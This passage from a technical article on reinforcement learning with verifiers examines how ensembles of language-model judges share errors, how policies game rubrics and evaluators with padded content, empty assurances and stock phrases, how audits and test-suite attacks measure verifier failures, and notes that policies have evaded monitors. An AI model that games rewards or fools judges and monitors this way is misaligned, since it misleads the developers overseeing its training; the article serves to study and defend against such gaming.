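| Three, majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Five, majority | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.98 |

Adding a second verifier of the same quality does not change J, whether the code requires both verifiers to accept or at least one. If the errors are random, the analysis by Rad and colleagues favours requiring both to accept on hard prompts and at least one on easy prompts. A third verifier helps only if the code takes a majority vote, since requiring all three to accept gives a lower J than using one verifier alone.

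If every verifier must accept, one rejection blocks the reward, and so does one missing verdict unless the code makes an exception. If one acceptance is enough, the policy only has to get past the weakest verifier, so the ensemble is easier to game than its best member. A majority vote is stricter than the second rule and looser than the first. If one of three verifiers times out, the other two still determine the result whenever they agree.

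The same distinction applies to scores, where the minimum is the closed version and the maximum is the open one. The mean lets one judge's approval offset another's objection. If three judges give scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the mean is 0.6, so a response that fools two of them still earns most of the reward.

A weighted vote gives accurate verifiers more influence. If the errors are independent and their rates are known, the best weights follow from Bayes' rule. The odds that a response is correct start at the policy's usual odds, and each verdict multiplies them by

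chance of this verdict if the response is correct ÷ chance of this verdict if it is incorrect

For example, suppose one verifier with 10% errors of each kind rejects a response, and two with 30% errors accept it. If half of all responses are correct, the odds that this one is correct are 1/9 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 0.60, a probability of 38%. A majority vote accepts the response, while the weighted vote rejects it.

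### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

If the verifiers share all their errors, using several is no better than using one. They all return the same verdict, so every rule in the table gives 10% false positives, 10% false negatives and a J of 0.80.

Partly shared errors are more realistic. Suppose that on 39% of responses the verifiers are either all right or all wrong together, and that on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two verifiers' errors is then 0.39. A majority of three now makes each kind of error 5.6% of the time instead of 2.8%, and a majority of nine 4.0% instead of 0.09%. Adding verifiers cannot bring the rate below 3.9%, because the shared errors alone occur at that rate.

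An ensemble is more likely to fail under training than under random errors, because the policy effectively searches for the ensemble's weaknesses. Suppose each trick has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of three judges, and so only a 0.8% chance of fooling all three. If the policy finds 100 unrelated tricks during training, there is a 55% chance that at least one fools all three, and reinforcement then makes that trick common.

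Judges' errors on real tricks are not independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, three models from different companies. If the three models' errors were independent, a majority vote would accept about 60% of such responses and a unanimous vote would accept about 8%. The unanimous vote could accept up to 14.6% if the other two models also accepted every response that GPT-4o wrongly accepts.

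### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often language-model judges err together. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On most of the tasks, the models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first follows from the second or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

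Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between these records for every pair of judges. A formula from survey statistics then converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.6 votes.

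The table compares the panel with its best member and with a simulation in which the judges had the same error rates but erred independently. On RewardBench, judges pick the better of two responses.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

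The comparison somewhat favours the best single judge, because a developer needs labelled data to know which judge that is. Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same developer than for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

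The language tasks probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and on those items nine models may share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. But on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the labels are fixed, it had 1.99.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with open models, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Different models are therefore better than copies of one model, but the advantage is limited because their errors are still correlated.

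### Learning the weights from agreement

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gained much more from an ensemble. Their method, Weaver, uses the weighted vote described above to combine 33 open reward models and language-model judges. But the weights require each verifier's error rates, which normally take a lot of labelled data to measure.

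Weaver estimates each verifier's error rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first rescales every verifier's scores to between 0 and 1 and turns them into accept-or-reject votes. It then drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, and finds the error rates that best explain how often each pair votes the same way. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to set the thresholds and estimate the overall share of correct responses.

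How often two verifiers agree can reveal how accurate they are. Suppose half of the responses are correct and each verifier accepts half of them. If each verifier accepts responses at random, both will accept 25% of them. If each instead makes errors on 10% of responses, independently of the other, both will accept 41%. Working backwards from 41% gives the 10% error rate without any labels.

The calculation assumes independent errors, and it dangerously underestimates error rates when verifiers share mistakes. Two verifiers that make identical mistakes both accept 50% of the responses, from which the method would calculate an error rate of zero. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would estimate their error rate at 5.8% instead of 10%. With many verifiers, the other pairs partly correct the estimate, but only if they don't share the same mistakes.

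Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver by generating 100 responses to each question with Llama 3.3 70B and using the ensemble to pick one. The table shows average accuracy across four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the response was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Reward model ranked first on RewardBench | 72.7% |
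| Mean score of the ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The plain mean of ten reward models did worse than the top-ranked one alone, so Weaver's advantage comes more from its weights and filters than from the number of verifiers. In a separate comparison, keeping every verifier gave 79.4%, while the best single filtering rule gave 85.2%. The best rule differed between benchmarks, so some of the headline score may come from choosing a filter for each benchmark.

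Kohli's panel barely matched its best member, and a difference between the tasks probably helps explain why Weaver gained more. When the task is to pick one response from many, a single judge that accepts 60 of 100 doesn't distinguish among the 60, whereas 33 votes rank them finely. Weaver's verifiers also varied in accuracy, by 29 percentage points on average in the larger set, so weighting their votes can help more than it would with nine frontier models of similar quality.

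The paper also reports an average correlation of about 0.03 between verifiers' scores and presents it as evidence of diversity. That figure is not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, which measures correlation between errors. If half of the responses are correct, the votes of two verifiers with independent 10% errors would correlate at 0.64, because both usually recognise a correct answer. A correlation near zero therefore suggests that most pairs of scores share little information, even about correctness, and does not show that good verifiers make different mistakes.

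Running 33 verifiers on every response takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the ensemble's output, and it kept 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy. Using that model as a training reward, though, would mean relying on a single verifier again, with weaknesses that none of the original 33 may have.

### Correcting for shared errors

If judges share a bias, a method might estimate and subtract it. *CARE* (2026) takes this approach with 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. Its statistical model assumes that scores reflect both a response's quality and hidden influences, such as length or style, that sway many judges at once. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and made the judges resistant to two of the stock phrases that had fooled them.

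Kohli was less successful with simpler corrections. One estimated each judge's error rates from how often the judges agreed, and another weighted judges by their accuracy on labelled items. At best they closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A third, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not test CARE but expects it to hit the same limit, because no weighting can recover information that none of the judges has.

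All these results come from fixed sets of responses, none of them written by a policy trained against the ensemble. Such training could undermine the corrections. Suppose a policy finds a phrase that fools four of five judges. Those four now agree on nearly every response, while the fifth keeps disagreeing. If the code re-estimates the weights from agreement, it will give more weight to the fooled judges and less to the only reliable one. A developer could avoid this by fixing the weights in advance or estimating them from labelled responses sampled during training.

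### One training verifier, three judges to check it

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel to monitor training but not to set the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A single verifier judged which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The verifier was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. On medical responses, the weak verifier disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria and the strong one on 8%.

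The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three judges rejected. Because it requires unanimity, this rule rarely counts a correct credit as false, but it misses any trick that fools even one judge. If the judges erred independently 10% of the time, the rule would count only 0.1% of correct credits as false, but would miss 27% of false credits.

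The table shows this share and the change in overall quality from the untrained model to the trained one. To measure the change in quality, judges compared the two models' responses without seeing the rubric and rated them on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False share of new credits, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| False share of new credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |
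| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

When the policy was trained with the weak verifier, its training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. The 14B and 32B policies exploited the weak medical verifier about as much as the 7B policy did.

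The false credits give some support to ensembles. In each case, a policy fooled one model but none of the three panel judges, so a reward that also required a panel judge to accept would have withheld the credit. But the policy was never rewarded for convincing the panel, and it might have found other tricks if it had been.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions. Both verifiers credited criteria that the response met only in part, inferred claims that it never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. This gives less reason for optimism, because verifiers that make the same kinds of mistake are more likely, though not certain, to fail on the same responses.

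### Why a panel cannot repair a rubric

Even with the strong verifier, training made the policy's responses worse overall because of the rubric. In the medical run with that verifier, the three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared responses without it. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher out of seven on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

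Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while 8.6% depended on an answer being accurate or leaving something out. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% and slightly lowered the share of other criteria met. Their evidence that the imbalance in the rubrics caused this difference is correlational, since they did not train on a rebalanced rubric. The imbalance is probably common, because listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

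A combination rule can change the outcome only when verifiers disagree. If the rubric gives a point for mentioning dehydration and the response mentions it in the middle of four irrelevant pages, every accurate judge awards the point, so the minimum, mean and majority are all the same. If the developer didn't want to reward that response, the judges all make the same error, however different the models are, because the error is in the rubric. More accurate judges wouldn't fix this, since they would follow the same faulty rubric more closely.

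An ensemble can help here only if some of its verifiers assess something different from the others. One judge could apply the rubric while another compares whole responses without it, and the reward could require approval from both. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison suggests that the second judge would often reject responses. However, they did not train a policy with this combined reward, and a policy could also learn to exploit the judge without a rubric.

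### Training against an ensemble

Developers tried ensembles of reward models before language-model judges were common. Two early papers give their findings in their titles: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). Herding means that the models share errors, a problem Kohli later measured in judges.

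Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report a less favourable result from a more recent run in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school-level mathematics without reference answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, close to that of a run rewarded with reference answers.

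When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances, such as the claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

They then used four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward, now the average of the four logarithms, rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned new versions of the same empty reasoning, which most of the evaluators scored highly.

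This ensemble was stricter than a plain average. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the plain mean is 0.68, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. A single very low score therefore reduced the reward sharply, but the policy still learned to overcome this. Other features of the test made gaming easier. The evaluators were small, one of them was the policy itself, and SmolLM3 had already given misleading rewards when used alone. Rentschler and Roberts did not try the minimum or a unanimous vote, and stronger judges might have taken longer to game.

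Even stronger judges can be gamed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced writing that also fooled the separate judge used to evaluate them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. They note that nobody has yet tested correlation-aware methods such as CARE inside reinforcement learning.

Rentschler and Roberts had more success with a little trusted information. In further runs, they included the reference answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the questions and fell only slightly at 1%. Egashira and colleagues needed far more help against the "python" trigger, using a perfect verifier on every second step.

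In Rentschler and Roberts's setting, a reference answer on one question in a hundred prevented a collapse that three extra evaluators on every question did not. This may be because they do not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so groups with small gaps in reward hardly move the policy. Once every response in a group contains the same assurances, an evaluator without the reference answer gives them all nearly equal rewards. The few groups with a reference answer still have a wide gap between the rewards for right and wrong responses.

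## Can gaming be detected before or during training?

Gaming raises the training reward, so a developer who watches only that reward will mistake gaming for progress. The policy that learned to write "python" kept earning rewards while its arithmetic collapsed. Developers who gate a reward on a check need a separate way to measure how often the check accepts wrong answers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even complete records of a training run cannot in general supply this information. They assume a pass-or-fail verifier that stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct response, so it errs only by accepting incorrect ones. The record holds every prompt, response and verdict, and anything the developer can calculate from these or from the policy, such as probabilities and gradients. It holds no other information about which responses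 are correct.

### Different errors, identical records

Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 responses. In one case all 600 are correct, and in another 300 of them are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both cases, and the training code uses only the verdicts. Given the same random choices, both runs sample the same responses, make the same updates and leave identical records. A monitor that reads only the record raises an alarm in both cases or in neither, so its chance of detecting the errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

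Knowing that errors exist doesn't help a monitor locate them. Suppose the accepted responses fall into two groups, A and B, one correct and the other wrong. The record is the same whichever group is wrong, so any label the monitor gives a response in A is right in one case and wrong in the other.

For the same reason, no rule based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce wrong acceptances without losing correct responses. An update that makes A rarer and B more common reduces errors if A contains the wrong responses, but it loses correct responses if A contains the right ones.

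This also applies to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty limits how much the share of responses that are wrong but accepted can rise, but it limits a fall in that share just as much. If the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two policies, is 0.02, the share can differ from its starting value by at most 10 percentage points.

The result rules out any guarantee that holds regardless of which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues point out that a monitor can still succeed on a particular task if it has some information about what the task requires. For example, a person can see that a single brace isn't an answer, even if the verifier accepts it. The result is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from reward curves or update sizes alone.

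### When reward rises and correctness falls

Under the same assumptions, acceptance and correctness are related by

correctness = acceptance × (1 − share of accepted responses that are wrong)

If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% of answers, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 40%, then the share of all answers that are accepted and correct rises from 42% to 48%. If the wrong share of accepted answers rises to 50% instead, the accepted and correct share falls to 40%, although the reward has gone up by the same amount.

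Moya and colleagues derive two influences on the share of wrongly accepted responses. The first is how common these responses already are. Training reinforces them in proportion to their share, so they tend to spread faster as they become more common. The second is how the responses resemble one another. If the changes that turn rejected responses into correct ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones, the share grows faster, and if they work against wrongly accepted responses, it grows more slowly or shrinks.

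In a simulation, a simple policy chose among a fixed set of responses, and the verifier accepted two thirds of its choices at the start. With an initial wrong share of 10%, correctness rose throughout the simulation. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the beginning. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also turn a rise into a fall, so a developer who has measured the wrong share still can't be sure whether training will improve correctness.

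The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked just the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the verifier, and 40% were wrong and failed it.

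During 20 rounds of GRPO, the acceptance rate rose while accuracy fell. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. This was a severe test, because the fine-tuning had taught the model to produce wrong answers that the verifier would accept, with as many examples of these as of correct answers.

### Correcting the update with audits

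An audit establishes whether an accepted response is really correct, for example by asking a person or a stronger verifier. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each update:

1. The developer audits a random share of the accepted responses, such as a quarter.
2. For each audited response that turns out to be wrong, the code calculates the change in the policy's parameters that would make it more likely. It multiplies this change by four, because only one accepted response in four gets an audit. The average over the whole batch estimates the direction in which wrong acceptances grow.
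3. The code removes the part of this direction that overlaps with the direction in which the verifier's reward grows.
4. It multiplies the remainder by a chosen strength and subtracts it from the ordinary update.

Correct responses and wrong acceptances often have much in common, so an update that suppresses one can suppress the other. The third step prevents this by removing the overlap. A small correction then leaves the acceptance rate practically unchanged. Since every accepted response is either correct or wrong, reducing the rate of wrong acceptances raises the rate of correct ones by about the same amount.

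Suppose the ordinary update would raise wrong acceptances by 0.6 percentage points and correct responses by 0.4. A correction of 0.5 points changes these figures to +0.1 and +0.9, so wrong acceptances still grow. A correction of 1 point changes them to −0.4 and +1.4. Wrong acceptances fall only if the correction is larger than the 0.6-point increase from the verifier's reward.

The formal guarantee also requires the audits to cover every wrong acceptance the policy might produce. Partial coverage can work if the audited errors resemble the unaudited ones. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

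This task was an easy case for partial coverage. The audits were always right, and the hint made the same shortcut available in every prompt, so suppressing the audited errors probably suppressed most of the others. Correcting audited errors would be much less effective against wrong programs that have little in common, like those that passed MBPP's original tests.

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also mean about 250 audits in a training step with 1,024 responses, if nearly all were accepted. A stronger verifier could handle that many, but people couldn't. Fewer audits make the correction noisier, because at a rate of 1% each error found has to count a hundred times.

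A simpler method could use the same audits. If the code deducts 4 from the reward whenever an audit finds an error, a wrong acceptance earns 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, which averages 0. Before any normalisation, the policy then trains on correctness, on average. This is equivalent to the correction above with a strength of 1 and no third step. In one simulation, a correction without the third step at first reduced correct responses along with wrong ones. But its strength was 6, equivalent to an average reward of −5 for each wrong acceptance, so the simulation doesn't show that the third step is better than a well-chosen penalty.

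### Testing checkers on answers of known correctness

A developer can also look for errors before training by testing the verifier on responses whose correctness is already known. Xin (2026) did this for four configurations of mathematics checkers in *Where the Verifier Fails*. The range of 53.8% to 95.2% that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this audit.

Xin started from 4,990 reference answers and applied 43 kinds of rewriting. Some rewrites cannot change the mathematical meaning and others always change it, so a checker that rejects the first kind or accepts the second has certainly made an error, and nobody has to judge the case. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts. The table covers the equivalent rewrites in formats that each checker is designed to handle.

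| Checker | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted, if it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different results on 49.9% of the rewrites. Most of the failures under these settings were unrelated to mathematics. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93.0% of failures.

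The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. When it failed, it returned no verdict, usually because it couldn't parse the answer. Training code that treats a missing verdict as a rejection would wrongly reject all these answers, while code that sends them to another verifier could recover most of them. An audit that counts crashes as rejections would miss this difference, and would report a false-positive rate of zero for a checker that crashes on every wrong answer.

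The cascade is the survey's multi-stage checker, which accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is 10,000 or more because its numerical stage tolerates a difference of 0.01%. It accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers averaged over all references, and that average alone would look like random noise.

Error rates in training would differ from these percentages, because a policy doesn't produce the rewrites in the same proportions. Xin also wrote 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare formats. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

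Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing, a software-testing method that generates many awkward inputs to find those a system handles wrongly. Ray ran the same responses through a loose verifier and a stricter one and looked for cases that only the loose one accepted. The loose verifiers, which contained deliberate bugs, accepted 83% of wrong mathematics responses, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none, as expected, since Ray wrote them to fix those bugs.

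The tests of existing software are more informative. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so they were wrong only by Ray's stricter standard. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all test responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third program, which checks the format of tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong responses because it couldn't read any of them. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the share of responses the verifier could read.

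Ray used a simple search instead of training a language model. The search kept and varied whichever answer templates earned the most reward. With the loose mathematics verifier, the average reward was 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward and the share of correct answers were both 0.76. Fuzzing of this kind runs on an ordinary computer, but it finds only the types of error that its author thought to generate.

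### Attacking test suites

For code, an auditor can ask a language model to write wrong programs that pass the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model received the tests and the beginning of the reference repair. A program then ran each passing patch and the reference repair on further inputs and compared their behavior.

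That last check lowered the result. The first version of the study, which Gupta and Joshi cite for their figure of 28.5%, counted 14 tasks as accepting a wrong patch. On three of them, the only "wrong" patches that passed were the reference repair or a trivial variant of it. The corrected figure is 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%, though a stronger attacker raised the figure again.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differed on a case described in the task |
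|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference repair | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch that behaves differently elsewhere may be a valid alternative. The rates depend as much on the attacker as on the tests. A policy in training doesn't see the reference repair, so the bottom row is probably closest to its situation.

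Repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily stop wrong patches from passing. SWE-bench Pro V2 received 404 hours of engineering repairs before its release, but Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Models that aren't asked to cheat submit wrong patches much less often than these rates might suggest. Rajan examined 873 repairs from the training data of an open coding model, all included because they had passed their tests. About one in five behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the task, and a language-model review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. In a newer training set the figure was 2.3%. No person checked these judgments, and policies under strong optimisation may behave worse. A developer needs both attacks, to measure what the tests permit, and samples of real output, to measure what a policy currently does.

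Rajan also shows that an audit's own repairs can easily fail. A language-model judge reported that new tests had fixed seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, they had fixed only one. In later work, each new test had to accept the reference patch and reject the wrong patch when run, and 290 of 324 wrong patches got such a test.

Attacks can miss flaws in graders that a simpler method finds. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference output in known ways, such as scaling or shuffling the numbers, and submitted the result. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output, and the one-shot attacks had not beaten any of them.

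Tests also reject good repairs, and this error may be more common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of software repairs. On 1,091 of them, the tests rejected an alternative repair that the auditing models considered reasonable, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of these. The tests often required a detail that the task description didn't mention, so the auditors tried adding the missing requirement to the description. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit.

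### Why an audit goes out of date

A verifier's error rate is an average over the responses the policy currently writes, so it changes as the policy learns to avoid or trigger the verifier's systematic errors. If a verifier rejects any answer followed by a full stop, and half of the policy's correct answers end with one, the false-negative rate is 50%, but it falls to zero once the policy leaves out the full stop. False positives can become more common as the policy learns to trigger them, which happened in the runs with a weak verifier, according to the three-judge panel.

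Almost every error rate in Gupta and Joshi's survey was measured on a fixed set of responses. One study they cite instead varied the model whose answers the verifier judged. A verifier without reference answers wrongly accepted 32% of incorrect responses from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. In another study, which used the policy's most common answer as the reference, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi regard it as a hypothesis that verifiers with trusted references also become less accurate during training. Rajan's results give this some indirect support, since the same tests were much weaker against the stronger of two attacker models.

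Fixing the errors that an audit finds doesn't remove the need for later audits either. In another study from the survey, researchers searched for short strings that fooled judges, then trained the judges to reject them. During reinforcement learning, wrong acceptances fell from an average of 655 to 42. When the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

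An audit's results seem to stay valid for longer when the policy doesn't learn to exploit the errors being audited. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang's study of MBPP found that 16 programs per task, sampled before training, were enough to predict where the original tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. An audit before training can also compare verifiers, as the selection-error audit did with some success. But the developer should repeat the audit on the policy's own responses as training proceeds.

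### What to log

The total reward does not show which of its parts is changing. If correctness falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while a brevity score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the total rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The code should therefore log each part separately, before normalisation, because group-relative advantages always average zero. For a gated reward, it should log the share of responses that pass the gate and the average soft score of those that do.

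Missing verdicts need a separate count for each cause, such as timeouts, parsing errors, truncated responses, crashes and unreadable grades, because a single total can stay level while crashes become rarer and endless loops more common. Recording how often each cause occurs on each type of problem also helps. Xin's cascade, for example, returned no verdict on any answer written as a set but handled most other formats.

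The most important entry is the score that a trusted verifier, often called an oracle, gives to a sample of the policy's responses. The sample should include both accepted and rejected responses. Suppose the training verifier accepts 90% of responses, and the oracle finds that 30% of a sample of accepted ones are wrong and 20% of a sample of rejected ones are correct. The estimates are then:

- correctness: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65%
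- false-positive rate: 0.27 ÷ 0.35 = 77%
- false-negative rate: 0.02 ÷ 0.65 = 3%
- Youden's J: 1 − 0.77 − 0.03 = 0.20

The verifier still appears to accept nearly everything the policy writes, but it has lost most of its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A developer who sees J falling from one checkpoint to the next can stop the run and inspect the accepted errors before they dominate the policy's output.

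Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and an oracle's reward alongside the training reward. They also recommend reporting the verifier's version and settings, which is justified by the disagreement between the two configurations of math-verify. They advise against treating the policy's entropy (how varied its output is) as a sign that training is healthy.

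Oracle checks are expensive, so a cheaper detector could choose which responses to send to the oracle, but the detectors in the survey are not reliable enough to replace the oracle. On artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, a language model achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once and 0.45 when it did not. For cheating that depended on the meaning of the code, the scores were between 0 and 0.4. Adding a detector's output to the reward is risky because training can then teach the policy to avoid detection instead of to stop cheating. Rajan cites earlier work in which policies evaded their monitors.
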